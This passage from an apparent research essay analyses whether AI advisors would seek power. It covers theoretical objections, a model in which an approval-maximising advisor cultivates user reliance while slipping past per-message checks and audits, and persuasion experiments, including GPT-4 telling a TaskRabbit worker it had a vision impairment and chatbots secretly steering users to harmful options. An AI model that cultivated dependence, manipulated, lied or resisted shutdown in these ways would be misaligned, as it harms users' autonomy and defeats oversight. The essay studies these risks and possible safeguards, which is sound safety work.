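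Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. Tarsney notes that this is slightly idealised. It is more idealised for an advisor, because an owner who knows the advisor is available may stop making their own plans, even if it stays silent. The advisor's presence would then change the outcome, and the advisor might be unable to recreate what would have happened without it.

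Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict which one an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer. The proof compares two positions, which can be pictured as two readers choosing among four suppliers. One reader rejects whichever one supplier the advisor warns against and picks one of the other three at random. The other follows the advisor's recommendation half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random.

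An advisor that wants to avoid one terrible supplier but likes the rest equally prefers the first reader, who never picks that supplier, to the second, who picks it one time in six. An advisor that likes only one supplier prefers the second reader, who picks it half the time, to the first, who picks it a third of the time. Neither reader gives an advisor more power for both goals.

Tarsney's objection matters less for an AI that could bring about nearly any outcome almost with certainty, since such power is useful for almost any goal. An advisor whose readers often refuse its advice is further from having that power than an agent that could carry out the same plans itself, so the objection is more serious for predictions about advisors than about direct agents.

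His last example, however, shows that talking can be enough. Some friends ordering pizza are so deferential that they would all accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the order just by speaking, and they all have it at once, without taking it from each other. An advisor with equally deferential readers would also have absolute power without taking control of anything, but its readers would have the same power only if they too could get any suggestion accepted.

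### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to using the theorems as evidence of an existential risk. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many AIs would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The last claim is much stronger than the others. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

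Turner and colleagues argue that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is mostly relevant once an AI is already trying to disempower people, since it explains why they can't easily stop the AI but not why it would try.

The gap is wider for an advisor. An agent that acts directly can acquire resources by itself once it has avoided shutdown, but an advisor that persuades its owner to keep it for another year still has to persuade someone at every later step. The theorems don't establish whether it can.

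Thorstad also questions how the theorems count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an AI can move around in but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the AI could do elsewhere, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

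In the retirement example with full compliance, suppose a retired advisor could choose among three Dreamland states instead of having only one outcome. The share of value assignments that favour extension would fall from three quarters to a half, and with nine states it would fall to a quarter. Dreamland is even more attractive to an advisor whose readers sometimes ignore it, because the advisor has full control only inside Dreamland. If there are three Dreamland states and the owner follows the advice only half the time after the extension, extension is best for about 32% of value assignments.

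Thorstad doesn't expect this to work on a real AI, which would probably treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But if so, the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what an AI will prefer, and shutdown being only one state is not good evidence that the AI will avoid it. This is a strong objection to relying on the count alone. To predict whether an advisor will try to avoid retirement, we would have to know which differences between outcomes it cares about.

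### Whether a permuted goal is a likely goal

Thorstad's last objection is that an AI maximises its own values, not permutations of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations in which he commits a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

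Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by considering only goals that fit the training data. But they still assume that all such goals are equally likely, and Thorstad objects that training makes some much more likely than others. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid crude mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

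This is weak evidence about what an AI will do, because a model can explain why an action is wrong and take it anyway. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably explain why breaking into a company's systems is wrong. Still, Thorstad is right that we can't learn from the theorems how likely training is to produce a given goal.

In principle, this objection applies equally to advisors and direct agents, since both get their goals from training. But developers can more easily train an advisor to care only about its present answer, by ensuring that its reader's later behaviour cannot affect its score. If training succeeds, the advisor values all later outcomes equally, so permuting those values changes nothing. Tarsney excludes agents that value all outcomes equally, on the grounds that they have no goals. Such indifference would be unusual in an agent that acts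 over many years, but not in a system that answers one question at a time.

According to Thorstad's summary, J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that under modest assumptions about what AIs want, there are few goals that nearly all of them would share, and that we can't show they will seek power in a harmful sense without assuming more about them. He accepts that AIs may tend to prefer choices that leave their options open, but he distinguishes this from trying to make those options as likely as possible to last. He adds that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

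Tarsney also quotes Gallow's warning that some definitions of power already include usefulness, which makes the claim that AIs will want power uninteresting. The warning applies both to AIs that only give advice and to AIs that act directly.

The point about having fewer agents to interact with matters much more for an advisor. A direct agent could replace the factory's engineers with machines and lose very little, but an advisor without readers can't affect anything. It therefore has a strong reason to want people to remain able to act, but not to want them to act independently, since an advisor with its own goals benefits most from readers who can do a great deal and rarely refuse.

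## When it pays an advisor to make people rely on it

In the retirement example, the owner's compliance rate ε was fixed, so the advisor could only adapt its messages to that rate. In August 2026, Adam Oberman of McGill University published a model in which the advisor's messages change the rate. He uses it to work out when an advisor does better by *cultivating reliance*, which means sending messages that raise future compliance but are less useful now than the best available answer.

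### How reliance grows and fades

Consider again the driver who stopped checking directions. The driver follows each recommendation with probability ε, and after each turn ε changes by this rule:

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(m)(1 − ε)

- ε is the driver's compliance rate now, and ε′ is the rate at the next turn.
- δ is the share of the driver's reliance that fades each round, for example because they spend some time on roads they know.
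- η(m) is how strongly the message *m* builds reliance. A flattering or reassuring message might have a high η.
- 1 − ε is the share of the driver's behaviour that is still independent. The less of it there is, the less a message can add.

Suppose ε is 0.2, δ is 0.02 and the message has an η of 0.01. Fading lowers ε to 0.196, and the message adds 0.01 × 0.8, so the new rate is 0.204. If the advisor sent such messages every time, ε would approach η/(η + δ), or one third, where growth and fading balance. Without fading, it would approach 1.

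How much reliance a message builds does not depend on what it recommends. For example, "Relax, I know this road, keep going straight" can raise a driver's reliance ε even if the driver was going straight anyway.

### What the driver can still guarantee

To measure what the person loses, Oberman imagines a contest. The person chooses a plan for all the rounds in which they don't follow the advice. The advisor then sends whatever messages would do the most damage to a particular goal *u*. The value that the person's best plan still secures is:

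W(u, ε) = max over plans, min over messages, of the value of *u*

The person has one such number for every goal they might have, and their power is the whole collection.

In Oberman's smallest example, someone chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 point to them and an easy one worth nothing. Without advice, they always choose the hard task. If the advisor always recommends the easy one, they follow the advice in a share ε of rounds and do the hard task in the rest. So at ε = 0.3, they can guarantee themselves an average of 0.7 points per round.

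Oberman proves that a higher ε never raises the guaranteed value for any goal, provided the advisor can recommend anything the person could do. An advisor that people obey half the time can imitate one that they obey 30% of the time by using its extra influence to recommend what they already intended, so the worst it can do is at least as bad as the worst the other can do. The condition is needed because an advisor that wanted the driver on side roads but could only say "take the motorway" would lose from greater compliance.

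This holds for each goal separately, so no assumption about which goals are likely could reverse it. The result therefore avoids the assumptions about goals that critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney object to in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Oberman doesn't need to assume a distribution of goals either, because he gives the advisor the single goal of being approved of, so his results can't show how many other goals would lead an advisor to do the same.

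The measure counts a loss even if nothing bad happens. If an advisor always recommends the hard task, the person does it every round, but they can still guarantee only 1 − ε, because they would not resist if the recommendations changed. Oberman takes this idea from republican political philosophy, in which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. For readers who care more about results, he also defines an overall index of loss that gives the advisor credit for its actual help. In this example, the credit exactly cancels the loss.

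### Answering or cultivating

The advisor's score in each round is the user's approval:

r = q(m) + αε

The first term is approval for the content of the message. The second is the extra approval that comes from reliance, because a user who already defers to the advisor questions the same answer less and rates it higher. The advisor has two useful messages. "Answer" gets the most approval for its content but builds no reliance, while "Cultivate" gets *c* less of that approval but raises ε.

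Suppose for now that reliance doesn't fade. A cultivating message costs *c* immediately. It raises compliance by η(1 − ε), so it adds αη(1 − ε) to the score in every later round. Those later rounds have a combined weight of γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1 − γ), so cultivating pays when:

αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c

For a user who starts with no reliance at all, this happens when γ is above a threshold:

γ* = c/(αη + c)

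Oberman works through the case where α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01. The advisor gives up 0.1 points now to gain 0.01 points in each later round, and the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9, all the later rounds together count as much as nine present ones, so the message gains the advisor 0.09 points, less than the 0.1 it gives up. At γ = 0.95 they count as much as nineteen, so the gain is 0.19 points and the message is worth sending.

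Each cultivating message leaves less independent behaviour for the next one to win over. The advisor therefore stops once ε reaches:

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ)

Oberman proves that the best policy is to cultivate in every round until then and answer in every round afterwards, because waiting would only postpone the returns. The table applies his formulas to a user who starts at ε = 0, with the best answer earning 1 point of approval.

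| Discount factor γ | Cultivating messages before the advisor stops | Final compliance rate ε | Gain in the advisor's total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.92 | 14 | 0.13 | about 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.47 | about 6% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 | about 40% |

At γ = 0.95, the advisor's score rises by only 6%, while the user in the hard-task example loses 47% of what they could guarantee. A small incentive for the advisor can therefore cause a large loss for the user. What the advisor did may also be hard to spot afterwards, because an auditor who starts reading in round 65 would find only the most helpful answers available.

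Fading raises the threshold to c/(αη + c(1 − δ)). With Oberman's numbers, cultivating isn't worthwhile at any level of patience if a tenth or more of a user's reliance fades each round. If reliance fades more slowly, the advisor may never finish cultivating. Oberman has no formula for its stopping point in this case, but he computed the best policy for four sets of numbers. Depending on the numbers, the advisor either topped up compliance whenever it dropped below a certain level or cultivated in every round. In one example where it cultivated in every round, ε settled at two thirds.

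### An advisor that only wants approval

The advisor in this model has no plan for the world and no preference about whether anyone does the hard task, yet a patient version of it ends up with a user who follows nine in ten of its recommendations. Oberman calls this the oracle's analogue of acquiring resources. The factory advisor closed the plant for a year to get a larger one, and by the same reasoning this advisor gives up some approval to get a more compliant user.

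The analogy is limited because money can earn more money, whereas in this model existing reliance makes further reliance harder to gain. The advisor also may not be seeking power at all. It encourages reliance because compliant users give better ratings, and it would do so even if their compliance changed nothing else. Strictly speaking, then, its influence is a side effect, but anyone who can change what the advisor recommends can still use it.

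An advisor with a goal about the world would have a second reason to make people rely on it. For the factory advisor, α would have to include both the approval its recommendations bring and the value of having them followed. If that doubled α to 2, the threshold would fall from 0.909 to about 0.833.

This advisor has a stake, in the sense used in the discussion of training, because its score depends on how people react to later messages. Scoring each reply alone would in effect set γ to zero. Oberman argues that an advisor's patience depends on its deployment, including how much it remembers and how long people keep using it. Safety tests of the model alone can therefore miss the risk, because a scoring rule that leads to honest answers in short relationships leads to cultivation in long ones.

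Companies already choose discount factors for systems that influence people. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a reward for Pinterest's recommendations that adds up what users do in the rest of the session, giving less credit to activity the later it happens. Pinterest recommends images and doesn't advise anyone, but its designers face the same choice of how far ahead to count users' activity.

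Oberman compares his model with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's economic theory of addiction, in which past consumption builds up a habit that fades with time. The consumer does the planning in their theory, and impatience makes addiction more likely, whereas the advisor does the planning in Oberman's model and is more dangerous when it is patient. A closer parallel is a company whose customers find it hard to switch. It charges low prices at first to attract them and raises prices once they are locked in.

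### Checking the advisor at launch

Suppose a company tests its advisor before launch and finds that new users hardly ever follow it. If they follow it with a probability of at most ε, then a single message can change what happens in a round with a probability of at most ε, whatever it says. No single message can therefore do much harm, but the test is nearly useless because every message stays within this limit, and a rule against exceeding it would never block one.

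Meanwhile, the messages raise ε. Oberman proves that a launch check can't usefully limit the eventual loss unless it accounts for the advisor's patience. In the hard-task example, a patient enough advisor will eventually take away nearly everything the person could guarantee, whatever the compliance rate at launch.

Inspecting each message for bad recommendations doesn't solve this either, because an advisor can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. An inspector would have to look at how the person's behaviour changes over many messages to notice the growing reliance.

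### Capping the advisor's influence

A cap is a rule from outside the conversation that keeps ε below a fixed level. For example, the factory's board might require the owner to make seven of every ten decisions without consulting the advisor. In the hard-task example, a cap of 0.3 means the person can always guarantee at least 0.7 points per round.

In general, the protection is much weaker, because a single bad decision can affect many rounds. Oberman shows that, with a cap, what a person can guarantee from now on falls by at most cap/(1 − γ)². Since the most anyone can lose is 1/(1 − γ), this bound is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the cap must be below 5%, and few people would pay for an advisor they may follow less than one time in twenty.

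Enforcing a cap also requires measuring ε, and chat records are a poor source for this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users say next but miss most of their later decisions. Unless the cap is low enough to rule out even one successful cultivating message, the advisor still has a reason to push compliance up towards it.

A cap also can't reverse a decision. Suppose the factory stands on a site that the owner could never buy back, and every week the advisor recommends selling the site. With a cap of 5%, the owner has a 5% chance of agreeing each week, and the chance that the site is gone within 50 weeks is about 92%. Oberman gives a similar example, in which a person who enters a bad state can never leave it. At launch, an owner with γ = 0.95 would value the expected loss at about half of what the site is worth, since the sale may come late. After the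 sale, the owner has lost the site's full value, and lowering the cap to zero wouldn't bring the site back.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

A reset returns compliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. It works by ending the session before the advisor has gained back what it gave up by sending a cultivating message.

With Oberman's numbers and γ = 0.95, an advisor that sends a cultivating message in the first round loses 0.1 points. In a 15-round session, it can gain 0.01 points in each of the other 14 rounds, which after discounting comes to 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097 points. That is slightly less than the loss, so the best policy is never to cultivate. A sixteenth round raises the total gain to about 0.102 points, which makes cultivating worthwhile.

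Very little changes for the user at that point. In a 16-round session, only the first cultivating message is worth sending, and it raises ε to just 0.01. In a 30-round session, the advisor would send 12 such messages and reach about 0.11, and in a 60-round session it would send 34 and reach about 0.29. The limit also depends on the advisor's patience. At γ = 0.99 it falls to 11 rounds, but it can't fall further, because ten later rounds at a hundredth of a point each can at best make up for the loss from sending the message.

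The longest safe session depends heavily on how quickly messages build reliance (η). If η is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the threshold for γ drops from 0.909 to 0.5, and the longest safe session at γ = 0.95 drops from 15 rounds to two. An advisor that cultivated reliance throughout a 15-round session could then raise it (ε) from zero to 0.77. The model therefore gives developers a reason to keep sessions short. But Oberman chose his numbers to illustrate the model and didn't estimate them from data, so developers can't use it to set a safe length without first measuring how quickly their own users come to rely on the advisor.

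It is also unclear what a reset would be in practice. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but ε is a property of the person, and deleting the chat history doesn't make a driver start checking the route again. If the driver's reliance carries over and the advisor's score includes later sessions, the message that cultivated the reliance will continue to raise the advisor's score after the wipe. Developers could instead remove the incentive by scoring each session separately. The driver would keep any existing reliance, but the advisor would gain nothing in later sessions from increasing it.

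Neither a cap nor a reset gets the factory site back once the owner has sold it. Both also make the advisor less useful, since a cap limits good advice along with bad, and a reset discards what the advisor has learned about the user.

### Whether reliance and approval rise together

The incentive in the model comes entirely from α, the extra approval that a reliant user gives to the same answer. If α is zero, cultivating reliance is never worthwhile for the advisor. Oberman assumes α is positive, and the evidence for this is indirect.

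*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' ratings of their conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation risked distorting their beliefs or when they handed value judgements or important decisions to the AI, as Oberman's model would predict. But they may have just liked what Claude wrote, and the study can't show how they would have rated a different reply. Ratings were well below average in conversations where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret, whereas in Oberman's model greater reliance always brings more approval, however the advice turns out.

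According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier studies of decisions made with AI help found that prompting people to think for themselves can reduce overreliance, though people rate such prompts less favourably. This is some evidence that an advisor can lose approval by discouraging reliance.

The model may overestimate *c*, the approval that the advisor gives up by cultivating reliance. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher than other replies. Flattery may build reliance too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a flattering AI as from close friends and family. If flattery raises both approval and reliance, *c*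 is negative, and even an advisor with no patience would cultivate reliance. No session would be short enough to remove the incentive. This is the most serious practical weakness of the reset, because the reset works only if the advisor loses approval by building reliance and must recover it later.

### A reader who thinks about the advice

The driver in Oberman's model either follows a recommendation or ignores it. A real driver told to leave the motorway might instead guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Responding this way could make people safer, because they can use the information in a message without handing over the decision. But a message can also influence someone who never complies, so ε may understate the advisor's influence.

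Oberman partly addresses this in a supplement. A person who can adapt to the messages can guarantee at least as much as one who can't. When ε reaches 1, though, both have lost the same amount, because neither ever acts on their own plan. He leaves open whether the loss grows steadily before that point.

The model's reader also never becomes suspicious. Compliance depends only on how strongly the messages build reliance and how quickly that reliance fades, so giving terrible advice does not itself reduce compliance. This suits a worst-case analysis but makes the model a poor predictor of how careful people behave. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the factory owner gives the advice less weight because they know what the advisor wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) also gives the user more control, by modelling someone who decides whether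 to engage at all with an algorithm that has its own discount factor. A patient advisor with such a user would have to consider whether messages meant to build reliance might drive them away.

### When good answers build reliance too

In Oberman's driving example, people stop checking the directions because the directions are usually right. But in his calculation of when an advisor benefits from cultivating reliance, the helpful answer builds no reliance at all, so the calculation leaves out the process that the example depends on.

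The forum essay *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* describes that process. Its author is about 80% confident that good advice leads people to delegate more, based on watching it happen in their own week. One person's impression is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible because people have good reason to rely more on a source that keeps being right.

Suppose helpful answers also increase reliance, with an η of 0.005, half that of a cultivating message. The advisor then gains less by cultivating reliance, because reliance would grow anyway, and the threshold for γ rises from 0.909 to about 0.957. An advisor with γ = 0.95 no longer has any reason to cultivate reliance, but its helpful answers alone raise ε to about 0.27 after 64 rounds and 0.68 after 229. Removing the advisor's incentive would therefore slow the growth of reliance without stopping it. A cap would still limit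 reliance, but it would restrict people's use of an advisor that has done nothing wrong.

### Losing the skill to do without it

Oberman always compares the driver with the same driver at launch, who could find the way alone. He acknowledges that real skills decline with disuse, but the model leaves this out. A driver who has forgotten the roads does worse than before even when ignoring the advice. This can happen without the advisor having any incentive to cause it. Neither a cap nor a reset would prevent it, and a driver whose compliance fell back to zero still wouldn't know the way.

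People disagree about whether this matters. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains GPS is no less empowered, because they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. That is reasonable as long as the GPS works and nobody has a reason to falsify the route. If an advisor might one day have a reason to mislead people, they need to be able to notice bad advice and find another way to reach their goals.

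## How far text can move people to act

In Oberman's model, each message raises the driver's compliance by an amount the modeller chooses. Persuasion experiments can replace some of that guesswork with measurements of what people think or do after a conversation with an AI. The researchers decide what the AI argues for, so the results show what messages can achieve but not whether an AI would try to achieve it unprompted.

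### What would count as a gain in power

Suppose the factory advisor argues for the larger plant. The owner might come to think that expansion is a good idea, or pick the larger design when someone asks which is better. Neither gives the advisor any power unless the owner later acts on it. The advisor gains power if the owner pays a deposit on the machines, because that commits money to the advisor's plan. It also gains power if the owner lets it place orders from now on, because it can then commit more money without asking again.

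Researchers have mostly measured opinions, along with some choices and a few small payments. The main experiments did not measure whether an AI could persuade someone to give it lasting authority.

### Changing opinions

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

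One part of the study is directly relevant to the argument that an advisor would choose its messages by their effects. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because the replies they wrote at each turn were too similar for the choice to matter much. A more capable AI could compare far more replies and plan several turns ahead, but the study did not test this.

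Giving the AI personal information about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The wording of the AI's instructions mattered more. Telling it to supply facts and evidence, the most effective prompt, made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

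In *Nature*, also in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported smaller effects on something harder to change, people's choice of presidential candidate. Before the 2024 election, they had 2,306 US citizens each talk with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. When the conversation was about policy, the chatbots moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump and likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, Science in Poland reports. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment provides little evidence about an advisor that people believe to be neutral.

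### Against people who persuade for a living

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade better than a skilled person, which the studies above did not show. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

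The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind. Across the debaters and two groups of ordinary people, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

The AI normally wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay. It lost its lead only when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half, and even then it tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds. The claims did not have to be true, and participants who heard a larger share of false ones were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

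The factory owner could copy this restriction by asking for short answers, but a useful factory design needs a lot of detail. It would probably be better to let the advisor write at length and have someone else check the claims before the owner reads them. The AI's advantage seems to come from giving people more information than they can examine during a conversation, and the owner can wait until after the conversation to decide.

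### From opinions to signatures and donations

People can change their minds without acting on it, and they sometimes act without having changed their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that measured both opinions and actions. An AI tried to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates. The persuasion attempts raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

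The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Arguing from facts about the issue, which works well on opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, was letting the AI combine all the techniques, including helping people plan when and how to act.

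The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but most of the signatures they produced came from people who did. A factory owner who has been considering expansion for a year may therefore need only a little encouragement from an AI advisor to go ahead. It would be hard to show that the advisor was responsible, since the owner's opinion would not have changed.

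These participants came closest to granting anything lasting when they agreed to receive updates, which allowed the campaign to contact them again. This was a very small concession, and an email subscription is easy to cancel.

The strongest evidence about money comes from the last of the experiments with expert persuaders. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had collected for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the fundraisers did, but the larger difference was in how much the donors gave.

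Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment shows that AI can outperform trained people at persuasion, at least in writing. But giving 21 pence to a well-known charity hardly goes against a person's interests, so the prediction has not yet failed. A fair test would need people to risk something they would regret losing.

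### Paying people instead

An AI with money can get some things done without changing anyone's mind. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

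The testers helped the model with the practical steps, so this is poor evidence that the model could have managed alone. But it shows that a stranger may do a small job for an AI without asking much about what the job is for. An advisor that can only write to its owner would still have to persuade the owner to pay for the job, and the owner could ask about its purpose.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

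In the experiments so far, the AI argued for one side and participants could see which. But an advisor that wanted influence would have good reason to appear neutral. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants. They imagined choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with a personal problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

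Some participants had a neutral advisor, while others had one that was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the good one. Participants switched to a harmful product in 61.4% of cases with this second advisor and 28.3% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%). For personal problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%.

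Most participants didn't notice the hidden aim. About 87% of those who discussed purchases with this advisor found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A third version, which also had a list of established psychological tactics, was no more successful, and 29% of its users became suspicious about its advice on purchases.

This experiment is the closest to the factory case because participants asked for advice from an advisor that hid its goal. But the sample was small, the choices were imaginary and the products had no recognisable brand names. People spending their own money may examine the advice more carefully.

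Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of its model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The model had a concealed goal, such as getting people to put more of an imaginary sum into a risky fund. The researchers also told one version to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and another not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that argued for one side, so the comparison measures how much more a conversation sways people than one-sided reading does.

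The results depended heavily on the subject. In the investment task, people who had talked with either version were more likely than the card readers to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy, not knowing that the bonus task was a pretence. In the tasks about public policy and health supplements, the conversations had no detectable effect on whether people committed money. In the health task, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences that people already had.

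The model with manipulative instructions used such techniques in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, and the version without them did so in 8.8%. Yet the two were usually about equally effective, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed. Together with Sabour and colleagues' result, this suggests that an advisor with a hidden aim gains little from recognisable tricks. It also means a company can't rule out a hidden aim by searching the advisor's messages for such tricks. A better test would compare what the advisor recommends with what would serve the user.

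### How quickly the effect fades

Most experiments measure people's opinions within minutes of the conversation. Those that measured them again later found that much of the effect had disappeared. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their experiments with expert persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though its results are clear. The table compares it with the one-month follow-up from the *Science* study.

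| What the researchers measured | Right after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of GPT-4o on opinions, *Science* study | full effect | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
| Effect of AI on opinions, expert study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Effect of human persuaders on opinions, expert study | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, too small to detect |
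| AI's lead over fundraisers, out of a £1 bonus | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence on a new £1 bonus after about 4.5 months, too small to detect |

Because the effect fades, delaying a decision can protect the owner. If large decisions had to wait a month, with no further advice from the AI in between, more than half of the effect might wear off before anyone signed anything. Without such a rule, the owner could sign a contract the same afternoon the AI persuaded them. The effect's fading would not undo the contract, just as it did not return the money participants gave to Save the Children.

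An advisor in daily use could also repeat its case before the effect wears off. Suppose each monthly conversation moves the owner's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains a month later. If the effects simply add up, the total shift just after each conversation grows from 10 points to 14, then 15.6, and levels off at about 16.7. It falls to about 6.7 before the next conversation. On these assumptions, repetition keeps the shift from fading away but raises its peak by only about two-thirds. The effects might not simply add up, since the owner could tire of the subject or become more receptive with each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions that still need research.

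### Experts and officials

An AI advisor trying to get a factory built would have to persuade engineers, bankers and planning officials. Most participants in the experiments were members of the public, who had no professional duty to get the answer right. The debaters were experts at persuasion, not at judging designs, so their defeat doesn't show that an engineer would be easy to fool.

Knowledge of the subject may help people resist persuasion a little. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 with those who knew more. However, these figures only compare the AI with human persuaders and don't show how far either moved the better-informed participants. In a UK test in August 2026, AI agents pressured a real software maintainer to accept code, and the maintainer refused it.

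Professionals can also rerun a calculation, ask for a sample or refer the matter to a colleague, but the participants in these experiments mostly had to judge the text by themselves. A study of professionals should let them use their normal checks, because a persuasive design document doesn't help the advisor if it fails a routine stress test.

### How much persuasion would be enough

People who worry about persuasive AI disagree about what it would have to do to be dangerous. Some think a slight effect on a very large number of people would be enough. Others think the danger lies in AI winning the trust of a few people who control money, computers or armies.

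A slight effect on many people could decide a very close election. Suppose a million people vote, 30% of them discuss the election with the same AI, and it changes the vote of one in every hundred of those. Because each of these 3,000 voters switches sides, the margin changes by 6,000 votes, or 0.6% of the total. This would not change the result of most elections. Where it did, the winning person or party would still have to do something that the AI wanted.

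Reaching that many people is usually the hard part. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that it is difficult to get people to have a 14-minute political conversation without paying them. This limits political campaigns more than AI advisors, because hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots every week.

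An AI that tilts its advice to millions of people leaves a lot of evidence. Suppose an honest advisor would recommend each of two suppliers half the time, and a biased one recommends its favourite 51% of the time. If an auditor asks the same question 40,000 times, chance alone will usually move the result by about a quarter of a percentage point, so a one-point tilt would stand out. This test works only if the auditor thinks of the right question and the advisor answers the auditor as it would answer a customer.

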